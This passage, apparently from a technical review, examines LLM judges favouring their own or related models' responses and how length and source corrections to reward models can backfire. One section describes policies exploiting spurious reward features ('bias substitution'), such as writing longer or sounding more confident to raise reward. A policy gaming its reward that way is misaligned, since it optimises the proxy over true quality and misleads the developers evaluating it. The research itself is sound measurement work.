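This control can remove nearly all of an apparent bias. The reasoning model QwQ-32B chose its own responses over those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct 93.0% of the time, but the gold judges chose them 92.4% of the time, so its DBG score was 0.6 points. Against the same Llama model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct chose its own responses 52.3% of the time and the gold judges chose them 54.5% of the time, so it slightly underrated itself. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B chose its own responses just 53.8% of the time, but the gold judges chose them 49.0% of the time, so its DBG score was 4.8 points.

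In the causal graph, the DBG score is meant to capture every effect of source on the verdict that bypasses quality, including effects through style. Style seems to account for part of the score. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both models' responses in the same "attractive" style, the DBG score of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2.

Small DBG scores are hard to interpret. On 100 prompts, human annotators gave the larger of two Llama models 63% of the wins and the gold judges gave it 66%, but the annotators and judges agreed on only 74% of the individual comparisons. A DBG score of two or three points is therefore no larger than the gap between the human and gold-judge win rates. The score also depends on how evenly matched the models are. A bias of 0.5 adds 12 points to a win rate of 50% but only about 3 to a win rate of 92%.

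Chen, Wang and colleagues found that larger models were less biased. Against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the DBG score was 41.7 for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and 2.1 for the 14B version. But a small judge can get a high score without favouring itself. If gold judges give a weak model 8% of the wins, and that model guesses when it judges, it will give itself 50% and have a DBG score of 42.

### Comparing a judge's errors about itself and about others

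Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. They measured the probability that a judge voted for its own response when that response was wrong or inferior to a reference response. They then replaced the judge's response with another model's response that had also lost to the same reference. If the judge votes for its own response more often than for the replacement, its general difficulty with the question can't explain the difference. This difference estimates the controlled direct effect of source, with quality fixed at "worse than the reference".

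They repeated four earlier studies in this way, with 37,448 evaluation pairs. On average, 89.6% of the measured self-preference disappeared, and half the results lost statistical significance. The table gives some examples.

| Judge and task | Votes for its own inferior response | Extra votes compared with other models' inferior responses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, general instructions | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
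| Llama-3.1-8B, general instructions | 39.1% | +6.8 points |
| Gemma-2-9B, general instructions | 43.5% | +22.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, facts | 62.0% | +19.3 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

The smallest Qwen judge, which had the high DBG score, seems to be guessing, because it picks the inferior response about half the time, whether that response is its own or another model's.

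In all of the cases behind the 89.6%, the judge's own response was the worse one, so no vote for it was deserved and the figure doesn't measure how much self-preference is earned. The control removes ordinary errors, which would have benefited any author. A reward model can therefore overrate a weak source simply because it can't detect that source's mistakes.

The average also hides large differences between judges, because those that underrate themselves offset those that overrate themselves. On the factual questions, the extra support for a judge's own wrong answers rose with the size of the Qwen model, from 2.8 points at 3B to 10.3 at 7B, 12.9 at 14B, 17.1 at 32B and 19.3 at 72B. This helps reconcile the two earlier studies. Larger judges are wrong less often, so their average bias is small, but when they are wrong, they favour themselves more than smaller judges do.

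The remaining preference may still not be favouritism towards an author. A judge that has made an arithmetic mistake may repeat it while checking the answer, and so accept its own wrong result. Roytburg and colleagues addressed this by using only replacement responses that gave the same wrong answer. The results were consistent with their main ones, though less precise. Chen, Wei and colleagues had found that reasoning before the verdict greatly reduced harmful votes. When Roytburg and colleagues compared the judge's own responses with those of others, such reasoning had mixed effects, and it increased self-preference in some Qwen models.

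### Keeping the response and changing the judge

Another way to hold quality fixed is to show the same response to different judges. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (*Who Judges Matters*, 2026) did this with four model families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A judge from each family compared every pair of families' responses to 194 prompts, in both orders, for 9,312 judgments. No judge saw its own responses, so the study measures preference for related models.

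Awuni and colleagues compared the support a family received from its own judge with the support it received from the other three judges. The more obvious measure, which compares the support a judge gives its own family with the support it gives the others, had a correlation of 0.95 with the families' overall strength, so it mostly reflected which family wrote the best responses. In the table, support is the share of comparisons a family won, with half a win for each pair in which the verdict changed with the order of the responses.

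| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from other judges | Difference between judges | Obvious measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62% | 54% | 8 points | 16 points |
| Llama | 54% | 51% | 3 points | 6 points |
| Gemma | 54% | 46% | 8 points | 6 points |
| Yi | 50% | 42% | 8 points | 0 points |

Controlling for quality halved Qwen's apparent 16-point bias and revealed a bias in Yi that weak responses had hidden. The average difference was 6.7 points. An engineer who subtracted all 16 points from Qwen would have removed 8 points of preference that judges from other families shared.

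This design estimates how the effect of source differs between judges. The effect of source through quality cancels if all the judges value quality in the same way. Any favouritism they share also cancels, so if all four judges overrate Qwen's responses because of their formatting, the comparison doesn't detect it.

Awuni and colleagues also had two people label a sample of the pairs. Adding these labels to a regression left the effect of family almost unchanged (0.370 without, 0.382 with). The design nearly guarantees this result, so it is weaker confirmation than it may seem. Every judge sees each family's responses equally often, so the quality of a response is unrelated to whether it comes from the judge's own family.

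Familiarity may explain part of the effect. Text from a judge's own family was more predictable to that judge, and adding predictability to the regression reduced the family coefficient by 61%. Awuni and colleagues don't treat this as the share of the effect due to predictability, because something else could make a response both more predictable and more appealing to the judge. The size of the overall effect is also uncertain. It fell to 3.7 points without the Qwen judge and rose to 21.1 points among pairs in which the judge gave the same verdict in both orders, although those pairs are a selected group.

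Newer models show the same pattern when they judge their own answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote each one. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. Moving up one place means beating one more of the seven other answers, which raises an answer's win rate by about 14 percentage points, so the ranks convert to win rates as follows.

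| Judge | Win rate it gives its own answers | Win rate other judges give them | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 48% | 42 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99% | 86% | 14 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 51% | 9 points |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 19% | 14% | 5 points |

Claude Opus 5 votes for itself most often, but the other judges support most of those votes. GPT-5.6 Sol votes for itself less often, and the other judges would give its answers slightly less than half of the wins. Revealing who wrote each answer reduced the average preference by only 0.09 places, so the judges must be responding mainly to the text. Ansari and colleagues had not finished the doctors' review of the answers, so the other judges are the only standard of comparison for these figures.

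### What a noisy quality score does

All of these designs hold quality constant or cancel it out. An engineer with one reward model and one set of ratings would more likely add a quality score to a regression and treat the remaining effect of source as bias. This overstates the bias whenever the quality score is noisy and the sources differ in real quality.

In the earlier worked example, correcting for length left a gap of 1.0 between models A and B, with 0.8 from quality and 0.2 from the bonus raters gave A's brand. Suppose the engineer has a quality score whose reliability within each source is 0.6. This means 60% of the variation in scores among one model's responses reflects real quality and the rest is random error.

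A response that scores one point above its model's average is then only 0.6 points better, on average, because part of its high score is luck. The regression therefore credits each point of the score with 0.6 points of utility. Random errors cancel in the models' averages, so A's average score is still 0.8 higher than B's. The regression attributes 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 of the gap to quality and the other 0.52 to source. In general,

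effect attributed to source = d + (1 − λ)g

where d is the true direct effect, g is the quality gap and λ is the reliability. If the engineer subtracts 0.52 from A's scores, the correction removes the 0.2 brand bonus and 0.32 of real quality.

| Reliability of the quality score | Effect attributed to source | Real quality removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
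| 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| 1.0 | 0.20 | 0 |

Even if raters gave A no bonus, a score with a reliability of 0.6 would produce an apparent source effect of 0.32. Collecting more data would make this wrong estimate look more certain. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the problem with ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise in hot weather. When they simulated 120 days of data and controlled for people's ratings of the heat instead of the temperature, a false link between sales and deaths appeared 92% of the time. In another calculation, with a reliability of 0.4 and 30,000 cases, even weak relationships produced a false finding 76% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

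The engineer knows the source of every response exactly, so only the quality score is noisy, and the error shrinks steadily as the score improves. Westfall and Yarkoni also found that false findings were most common at moderate reliability, which might suggest that a slightly better score could do harm. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* shows that this pattern is an artifact, using a derivation that lets the two variables have different reliabilities.

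Matching responses on a noisy score has the same flaw as regressing on one. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models compare their own responses with others that two benchmark judges had scored within 0.25 points of them on a ten-point scale. Eight models favoured their own responses, nine favoured the others, and three showed no clear preference. The two benchmark judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.66. If that approximates the reliability of one judge, and the judges' errors are independent, the average of their scores has a reliability of about 0.8. Responses with equal scores would then still differ in true quality, on average, by about a fifth of the true gap between the two models.

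Yang and colleagues measure how often each judge chooses its own response, then subtract how often it chooses a designated response when two other models wrote the pair. They intend this baseline to remove general tastes in style as well as inconsistency, but it doesn't remove the tastes. Either response in a pair can be the designated one, so a taste for one style cancels out of the baseline. A judge that likes concise answers and writes concisely would still appear to favour itself. This may be one reason why Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly disfavoured its own responses in their study, while all eight judges tested by Ansari and colleagues, including two Claude models, favoured theirs.

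### Ways to reduce the error

The simplest remedy is to rate each response several times. If the errors are independent, the average of k ratings has reliability

λ_k = kλ / (1 + (k − 1)λ)

Averaging four ratings, each with a reliability of 0.6, gives a reliability of 0.86 and lowers the effect attributed to source from 0.52 to 0.31. Averaging ten lowers it to 0.25, which is still above the true effect of 0.20.

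The engineer can also correct the regression for the noise. Dividing the slope of 0.6 by the reliability of 0.6 gives the true slope of 1, and the effect attributed to source becomes 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which make a similar correction by estimating quality from what several measures of it have in common.

This correction depends on an accurate estimate of reliability. If the true reliability is 0.6, assuming 0.7 gives a source effect of 0.31, and assuming 0.5 gives 0.04. Reporting results for a range of reliabilities is safer. *Beyond Mean Score Differences* does this for a study of cognitive tests, assuming 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95. The engineer should also estimate reliability within each source, because pooling very strong and very weak models adds real variation between models, which makes reliability look higher.

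Checked answers have little random error, but they usually measure only part of quality. Suppose 0.5 of A's 0.8 lead comes from correct answers and 0.3 from clearer explanations. If correctness and clarity vary independently within each model, a regression that controls perfectly for correctness will still attribute 0.5 to source, including the 0.3 that comes from clarity. Checked answers are therefore most useful where correctness is nearly all that matters, as in a calculation with one numerical answer.

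### When the gold judge shares the bias

A quality measure can also make a biased judge look fair. Suppose the engineer's quality score is perfectly reliable but includes the same undeserved 0.2 bonus for A that the raters give. A's average score is then 1.0 higher than B's, which accounts for the whole gap, so the regression shows no source effect.

Repeated ratings don't help here, because averaging removes random errors but keeps a shared bias. With one rating at a reliability of 0.6, the regression would attribute 0.40 to source. As the engineer added ratings from the same biased scorers, this estimate would fall past the correct 0.20 and approach zero. A shrinking estimate could therefore mean that the noise is disappearing or that the shared bias now makes up most of the remaining error.

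Judges share some preferences. In the medical study, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better, after accounting for the question, the judge and the model that wrote the answer. If all eight judges overrate length, comparing each judge with the other seven treats the shared part of that bias as merit.

Both Chen, Wang and colleagues and Yang and colleagues chose gold judges from different families than the models they tested. This prevents a gold judge from favouring its own family, but it may still share the tested model's preference for length or formatting. Roytburg and colleagues used model judges as the standard for open-ended tasks and acknowledge that those labels may contain biases unrelated to authorship. Human labels help only if people don't have the same bias.

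### From judges to reward models

The results about measurement error also apply to reward models, because those results don't depend on what produced the scores. Comparing several scorers on the same responses also works for them. RewardBench 2 made this comparison and found that reward models tend to favor responses from the language models they were built on.

Suppose the engineer's reward model and the strong model share a base model. The raters gave the strong model 76% of the wins, reward models with other bases give it 82%, and the engineer's reward model gives it 88%. Of the twelve points above the raters' figure, six are specific to the engineer's reward model and are probably a bias. The other six could reflect mistakes that raters missed or a taste that all the reward models share, so the comparison gives no reason to remove them.

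The effect sizes don't carry over to reward models. A typical reward model writes no responses, so it has no answers of its own to favour and no record of which questions it gets wrong. The engineer could use its base model's answers instead, but reward training may have changed how the reward model treats them. Order effects also diluted the family preference that Awuni and colleagues measured, and a reward model that scores each response separately has no order effects.

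A reward model learns its preference for a source partly from labels, so some of that preference may reflect real differences in quality. None of the studies of judges measures this learned preference. Reward models also differ, so a correction that suits one scorer may be wrong for another. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that Skywork lacked the bias towards long responses that three other judges had.

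The evidence applies most directly when a language model labels the preference pairs, because its favouritism then becomes part of the training data. Awuni and colleagues found that when one judge on a panel came from the same family as one of the candidates, 18.5% of the outcomes differed from those of a panel balanced across families. An engineer can avoid much of this favouritism before training by choosing judges unrelated to either model, which leaves the difference in quality in the labels.

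## What benchmark scores can and cannot show about a correction

If one of these corrections raises the reward model's accuracy on a benchmark such as RewardBench, the corrected scores agree more often with the benchmark's labels. But other models wrote the benchmark's responses, and during training the reward model will score only what the policy writes. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that benchmark accuracy may be misleading if the two kinds of response differ a lot.

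Benchmark accuracy predicts training results to some extent. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise, then used each one to improve a policy. Reward models with higher RewardBench accuracy generally produced better policies, as judged by the other reward models. The rank correlation was 0.75 with best-of-n and 0.61 with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, but reward models with similar accuracy sometimes produced very different policies.

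*R-Align* (2026) gives an extreme case in which two language models used as reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, scored about equally well on three benchmarks. Researchers used each to train the same policy, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, but the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed on tests of general ability, science, programming and instruction following. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), the scores from a 7-billion-parameter reward model rose mainly because the policy wrote more, which did not happen with a 72-billion-parameter one. Malik and colleagues conclude that good benchmark accuracy is necessary for RLHF but not sufficient.

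A benchmark that resembles the intended use may predict downstream results better. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its scores correlate much more strongly with best-of-n and PPO results than other benchmarks' scores do. But even a benchmark that ranks reward models well may not show what a particular correction removed.

### A check that a correction always passes

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, explain why. They distinguish the policy's responses from the audit data, a fixed set of prompts and responses on which a developer measures a bias and later checks whether it has gone. They define the reward's linear reliance on a list of features Φ, such as length, stated confidence and sycophancy, as

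g = E[ΦΦᵀ]⁻¹ E[Φr]

where r is the reward and E is the average over the audit data. This is the formula for an ordinary regression. The number g_i is how much the reward rises with feature i when the other listed features stay the same. The standard correction is a projection, which subtracts the part of the reward that the regression assigns to that feature:

r′ = r − g_i × (feature i)

A new regression on the same data will give exactly zero for feature i and the old values for the other features, even if the correction has removed real quality.

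In the earlier worked example without the brand bonus, a regression on length alone gives a slope of 0.50 for every 100 words, and subtracting it removes half of the quality gap between models A and B. A regression of the corrected scores on length alone would then give a slope of zero, so the correction would appear to have worked. Subtracting only the true effect of length, 0.30, would leave a slope of 0.20 because model A's answers are both longer and better, and the engineer might wrongly conclude that some length bias remained.

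### What can happen to the policy

Lamparth and colleagues therefore classify corrections by their effect on training. They compare a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward at the same β, and check whether the true reward changed and whether any other spurious feature (one that should not affect the reward) changed.

| Average true reward | No other spurious feature changes | Another spurious feature changes |
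|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Bias substitution happens when a correction for one feature makes the policy exploit another. For example, a policy that can no longer gain by writing more may start to sound more certain. The outcome can also depend on the audit data. A length correction based on human votes may affect sycophancy differently from one based on a language model's verdicts.

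In this scheme, overcorrection means that the trained policy got worse, whereas elsewhere it means that the correction removed real quality signal from the reward. A small invented example shows that one can happen without the other, and that a benchmark can fail to distinguish a helpful correction from a harmful one.

### One benchmark score, opposite results

Suppose the true reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the engineer's reward model adds 1.5 to that reward for any long answer. Each benchmark pair contains one correct and one wrong answer, and the four combinations of long and short are equally common. The reward model misranks only the pairs in which the correct answer is short and the wrong one is long, so its accuracy is 75%. Removing the 1.5 raises its accuracy to 100%.

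The engineer trains two policies with both versions of the reward. Before training, half of each policy's answers are long, and 60% of all its answers are correct. In one policy, 80% of long answers and 40% of short answers are correct, and in the other these figures are reversed. With β = 1, training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(reward) and then rescales. The factor for a long correct answer is therefore 12.2 under the original reward and 2.7 under the corrected one.

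| Starting policy | Correct before training | Trained on original reward | Trained on corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers are usually better | 60% | 88% | 80% |
| Short answers are usually better | 60% | 71% | 80% |

The correction makes one policy eight points worse and the other nine points better. The benchmark score is perfect in both cases because the benchmark's pairs contain no information about how length and correctness are related in each policy's answers.

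The corrected reward is exactly the true reward, so the eight-point loss isn't a loss of quality signal. The length bonus had also pushed the first policy towards correct answers, so removing it weakened the training. If the engineer lowers β to 0.37, the corrected reward moves this policy as far from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, as the original reward did, and 96% of its answers are correct. A fair comparison should therefore test the two rewards at equal KL divergence as well as at equal β.

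### Why no score on fixed data is enough

Lamparth and colleagues proved that this problem affects every score that depends only on the audit data. Their theorem covers ranking accuracy, win rates, accuracy on style-controlled pairs and any combination of them, even if the score uses the true reward of every audit response. For any β, they construct four starting policies for which the audit data, the reward and the correction are identical, but the correction has a different outcome for each policy.

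The proof uses three features, which can stand for length, confidence and quality. The reward is their sum, the true reward is quality alone, and the correction subtracts length. In the audit data the features are uncorrelated. In a starting policy's responses, each feature follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, but length may be correlated with the other two. Training then shifts the policy's feature averages by

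Σc / β

where c lists the reward's weights on the features and Σ contains their correlations in the starting policy's responses. Removing length from the reward therefore changes average confidence by minus its correlation with length, divided by β, and does the same for quality. The table uses β = 1 and sets the one free value in the proof to 0.25.

| Length's correlation with confidence | Length's correlation with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
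|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Adding more test questions or more features to the benchmark doesn't help, because the correlations that determine the outcome exist only in the policy's responses.

The classification counts any change in another spurious feature as substitution, even when the policy becomes less overconfident, as in the third row. The result in that row also depends on keeping β fixed. The original reward then produces an average quality of 1.25 and the corrected one 1.00, but if both policies may move equally far from the starting policy, the corrected reward produces 1.50. In the last row, the corrected reward still does slightly worse at equal distance, 1.41 against 1.50, so the theorem doesn't depend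 entirely on weaker training.

Lamparth and colleagues recognise that corrections change the scale of the reward and recommend reporting its spread before and after correction. They also suggest applying only a fraction of the correction. If some fraction beats no correction, the full correction was too large. If none does, they infer that the correction removed useful information. This inference can be wrong when β is fixed. In the example with long and short answers, no fraction helps the first policy, even though the full correction leaves a perfect reward.

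A companion theorem shows that training a policy on each version of the reward, then measuring the change in true reward and in every other spurious feature, is enough to identify the outcome. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since those measurements define the outcomes. In practice, the developer needs an independent measure of quality and a list of features to watch. A clean result then rules out substitution only among the listed features.

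The impossibility theorem also assumes that the audit data don't come from the starting policy. If they do, and β is known, the engineer can weight each response by exp(reward/β) to estimate the results of training without running it. With 1,000 checked answers from the first policy in the example, this would give estimates close to 88% and 80%. The method becomes unreliable if training favours responses that the starting policy rarely produces, because the sample will contain few of them.

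### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

To look for substitution in actual training, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, an algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork model supplied the reward, and a penalty discouraged length:

reward = Skywork's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

The experiment used penalty levels of 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds for each, and trained every policy for 600 steps on UltraFeedback prompts. Each policy then answered 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and 1,000 from TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers. For each TriviaQA answer, the policy also gave a probability that the answer was correct.

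| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length, tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

The penalty shortened the responses as intended, but at the highest penalty the policy's TriviaQA accuracy was 15 points lower than with no penalty, and its stated confidence became a poorer guide to which answers were right. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed both problems and called the penalty a success. Training without the penalty caused neither problem. Sycophancy did not change significantly.

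Lamparth and colleagues classify the result at λ = 8 as harmful substitution. They point to earlier evidence that reward models favour confident answers and can penalise correct answers that express doubt. Expressing doubt takes extra words, so a length penalty further rewards the policy for leaving it out.

The evidence is stronger for the loss of accuracy than for this explanation. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points to 43, and lower accuracy accounts for 15 of the additional 19 points. The researchers didn't test whether the reward model's preference for confidence caused the change, and they didn't measure refusals. Results also varied considerably between seeds, with a 95% interval of 29% to 52% for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8. At λ = 4, the changes were in the same direction but too small to be conclusive.

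The experiment used one policy, one reward model and one set of prompts, and the researchers chose the penalty levels by hand instead of estimating how much the reward model relied on length. The experiment is good evidence that a length penalty can reduce accuracy without affecting MMLU scores, but it doesn't show that a carefully estimated correction would do the same.

### Tests of published length corrections

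Lamparth and colleagues also tested two published corrections on five reward models. One was post-hoc calibration, which subtracts from each response's score the average score of responses of similar length. The other, from *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026), removes the direction in a reward model's internal activity that separates long responses from short ones. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct generated 64 answers to each prompt, and each reward model picked the best one.

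Across responses to all AlpacaEval prompts together, calibration cut the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n compares only responses to the same prompt, and among those the average strength rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. The table gives the correlation within prompts for each reward model, and the length-controlled win rate of the answers picked after correction against those picked before it.

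| Reward model | Correlation before | Correlation after calibration | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, internal correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

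Calibration turned all three Skywork models' preference for longer answers into a preference for shorter ones. The Allen Institute's model already preferred shorter answers to the same prompt, and both corrections made its choices worse. On GSM8K, calibration instead left every reward model favouring longer answers, and the Allen Institute model's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

These results show that a correlation measured across all prompts can be a poor guide to how a reward model chooses between answers to one prompt. They are weaker evidence that calibration harms quality, because calibration's win rates are all within two points of 50% and the length-controlled win rate is somewhat sensitive to length. The researchers used the same standard calibration strength for every reward model, so tuning the strength might improve the results.

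Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. None reported enough to establish success. In five, the true reward fell in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of these comes from the tests just described. Twelve reported better policies but didn't measure enough other features to rule out substitution. The remaining thirteen didn't isolate the correction's effect on a policy's true reward. No work measured whether its policy became more confident, so damage like that seen in the TriviaQA experiment could have gone unnoticed.

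Many of these corrections may have worked, even though this hasn't been proven. Crome, which trains a reward model on answers rewritten to change one quality at a time, is one of the twelve reported to produce better policies. Its evaluation covered length and refusals of harmless requests as well as quality, but not confidence or sycophancy. Refusals were between 0.1 and 0.7 points more common than with the uncorrected reward model, a small side effect.

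A drop in a reward model's accuracy can be a poor indicator of how good the resulting policy is. Singhal and colleagues (2024) balanced the lengths of chosen and rejected responses in their training data. The reward model's accuracy fell by similar amounts on two datasets, 8.1 and 6.9 points, but a simulated judge preferred the resulting policy to the ordinary one in 57% of comparisons on the first and only 44% on the second. On a third dataset, accuracy fell almost to chance and training failed, which fits the view that some accuracy is necessary.

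### When length, or source, is a mediator

To use this classification, a developer has to decide which features are spurious. Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious if the average true reward doesn't depend on it once the prompt and all other listed features are known. Length often doesn't meet this definition, because longer answers can be more complete. Length is also linked to hedging and sycophancy, so it may mediate several effects on quality.

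If length fails the test, it counts as relevant to quality under the theory, and a shift towards longer answers doesn't count as substitution. The theory doesn't separate useful detail from padding. Lamparth and colleagues argue that anyone who corrects for a feature has already declared it spurious, so the theorem still applies. Their argument is reasonable for testing a developer's claim that a feature is spurious, but the theorem can't show whether that claim is correct.

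The correction also removes an association rather than a causal effect. Removing only the direct effect of length would require interventions, such as rewriting answers, or strong assumptions that preference data can't justify. The distinction matters even more for source, which can be relevant to quality or spurious depending on what else the engineer has measured. If the feature list contains only length and formatting, source is relevant because the strong model makes fewer errors. Source becomes spurious once the list also includes everything that makes an answer good.

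Source has a further peculiarity that length doesn't share. During training, one policy writes every response, so source doesn't vary at all.

### A constant offset cancels in training

In RLHF, the ideal policy gives response y to prompt x the probability

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where π₀ is the starting policy and Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. If the engineer subtracts a constant b from every reward, the numerator shrinks by a factor of exp(−b/β). Every term in Z(x) shrinks by the same factor, so the policy doesn't change.

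*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves this for any two rewards whose difference depends only on the prompt, which *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) writes as r(x,y) − r′(x,y) = f(x). A separate offset for mathematics, or even for each prompt, therefore also cancels. GRPO removes such an offset at every step because it compares each response's reward with those of other responses to the same prompt.

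Suppose the engineer wants to train the strong model further and subtracts 0.84 from all its scores to match the raters' 76%. Two responses that scored 3.00 and 2.00 now score 2.16 and 1.16. The difference is still 1, so at β = 1 training still multiplies the odds of the better response over the other by exp(1), or about 2.7. If the engineer instead matched the raters by shrinking all score differences to 58% of their size, the effect on training would be the same as raising β from 1 to 1.72.

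The offset could still change a benchmark score, even though the engineer would train exactly the same policy with or without it. If the benchmark compares the strong model's responses with other models', subtracting 0.84 will reverse some rankings, and accuracy may rise or fall.

### A reward model that sees only text

The constant cancels only if the engineer subtracts it outside the reward model. A reward model that receives only text can't learn such a constant, so retraining it to close the source gap changes how it scores features of the text. The change affects which responses the policy learns to write if the amount of a feature varies among the policy's responses, and otherwise cancels like any other constant.

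Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of text features. Let w be the weights and d the difference between the two models' average features. The source gap is then w · d, and closing it requires a change δ in the weights such that δ · d = −w · d. Many changes satisfy this condition. The one that alters scores within each source the least, in mean squared terms, is

δ = −(w · d) × V⁻¹d / (d · V⁻¹d)

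where V is the covariance matrix of the features within each source. The features that best distinguish the models lose the most weight, including any that reflect quality.

In the earlier worked example, model A's answers are 0.8 better in quality and 200 words longer than B's, and both features have a variance of 1 within each model. If the reward model gives quality a weight of 1 and each 100 words a weight of 0.3, the source gap is 1.4. Closing the gap this way lowers the weight on quality to 0.76 and the weight on length to −0.30. The next table shows how A would change if the engineer trained it at β = 1 and the features were normally distributed.

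| Correction | Source gap | Change in A's average quality | Change in A's average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 | +1.00 | +30 words |
| Subtract 1.4 from each of A's scores | 0 | +1.00 | +30 words |
| Retrain on text to close the gap | 0 | +0.76 | −30 words |
| Subtract the true effect of length | 0.8 | +1.00 | 0 |

Subtracting a constant and retraining on text both close the source gap, but subtracting a constant leaves the length bias intact, while retraining reverses it and weakens the incentive to improve quality. Only correcting for length has the intended effect on the policy, although it leaves a source gap of 0.8.

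The damage depends on how well the reward model can predict the source from irrelevant features. Suppose A also has a harmless verbal habit, independent of quality and length, and the models' averages on it differ by four within-source standard deviations. The smallest change would then apply most of the correction to this habit. The weight on quality would fall only to 0.95, and the policy would mainly learn to drop the habit. Models from the same family have fewer distinctive habits, so closing a gap between them could remove more real quality.

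These weights and policy changes are calculated from invented numbers, and training a neural network may not produce the smallest change. The cancellation of a constant is a mathematical result. The experiments by Lamparth and colleagues concern length and don't measure the effect of removing source. The closest measurement comes from CHARM, where an offset for one over-valued model produced training labels that disfavoured emoji. Although the correction was aimed at one model, those labels could train the reward model to penalise emoji in any policy's responses.

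## Tests that separate real quality from source bias

No single test can show how much of the strong model's lead in reward comes from real quality and how much from bias, because each test holds only part of quality fixed or changes only part of the text. Several tests together can narrow the possibilities. The engineer should check the data first, since no analysis can make up for missing comparisons.

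### Before running any test

The engineer first has to identify which effect matters for the decision. If the reward will only train the strong model, what matters is how scores vary among that model's own answers, because a constant offset cancels. If the reward will also pick training examples from a mixed pool, the direct effect of source with quality held fixed matters too. Correcting for length requires knowing the effect of length with source and prompt held fixed. The engineer can test a specific question such as "does the reward score the strong model's answer higher when both answers are correct?", whereas "is the reward biased towards the strong model?" is too vague to test.

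The next check is how prompts were assigned to each source. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses votes from Chatbot Arena, which picks the two competing models at random. Having both models answer every prompt is safer still. If prompts were assigned some other way, the engineer can train a classifier to predict the source from the prompt alone. If it beats chance on new prompts, the sources received different kinds of prompts, and the engineer should compare only answers to the same prompt. The classifier can miss differences that don't show in the text, such as how expert the user was.

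Filtering can unbalance a balanced design. Frick and colleagues had four models each answer benchmark questions 32 times, then dropped most prompts on which a model got fewer than 10% or more than 90% of its answers right. They filtered each model's responses separately, so a strong model lost more easy prompts and a weak one lost more hard prompts. The remaining data can still be used to compare responses from the same model, but the four models' averages no longer reflect their true difference in quality.

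Finally, the two sources have to overlap in quality. If the strong model answers 98% of prompts correctly and the weak one 10%, independently of each other, only about two prompts in 1,000 will have a right answer from the weak model and a wrong one from the strong model. A regression will still produce a coefficient for source, but almost entirely by extrapolation. The Olmo 3 pairs have a more basic problem, because source determines every label.

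### Slopes within and between sources

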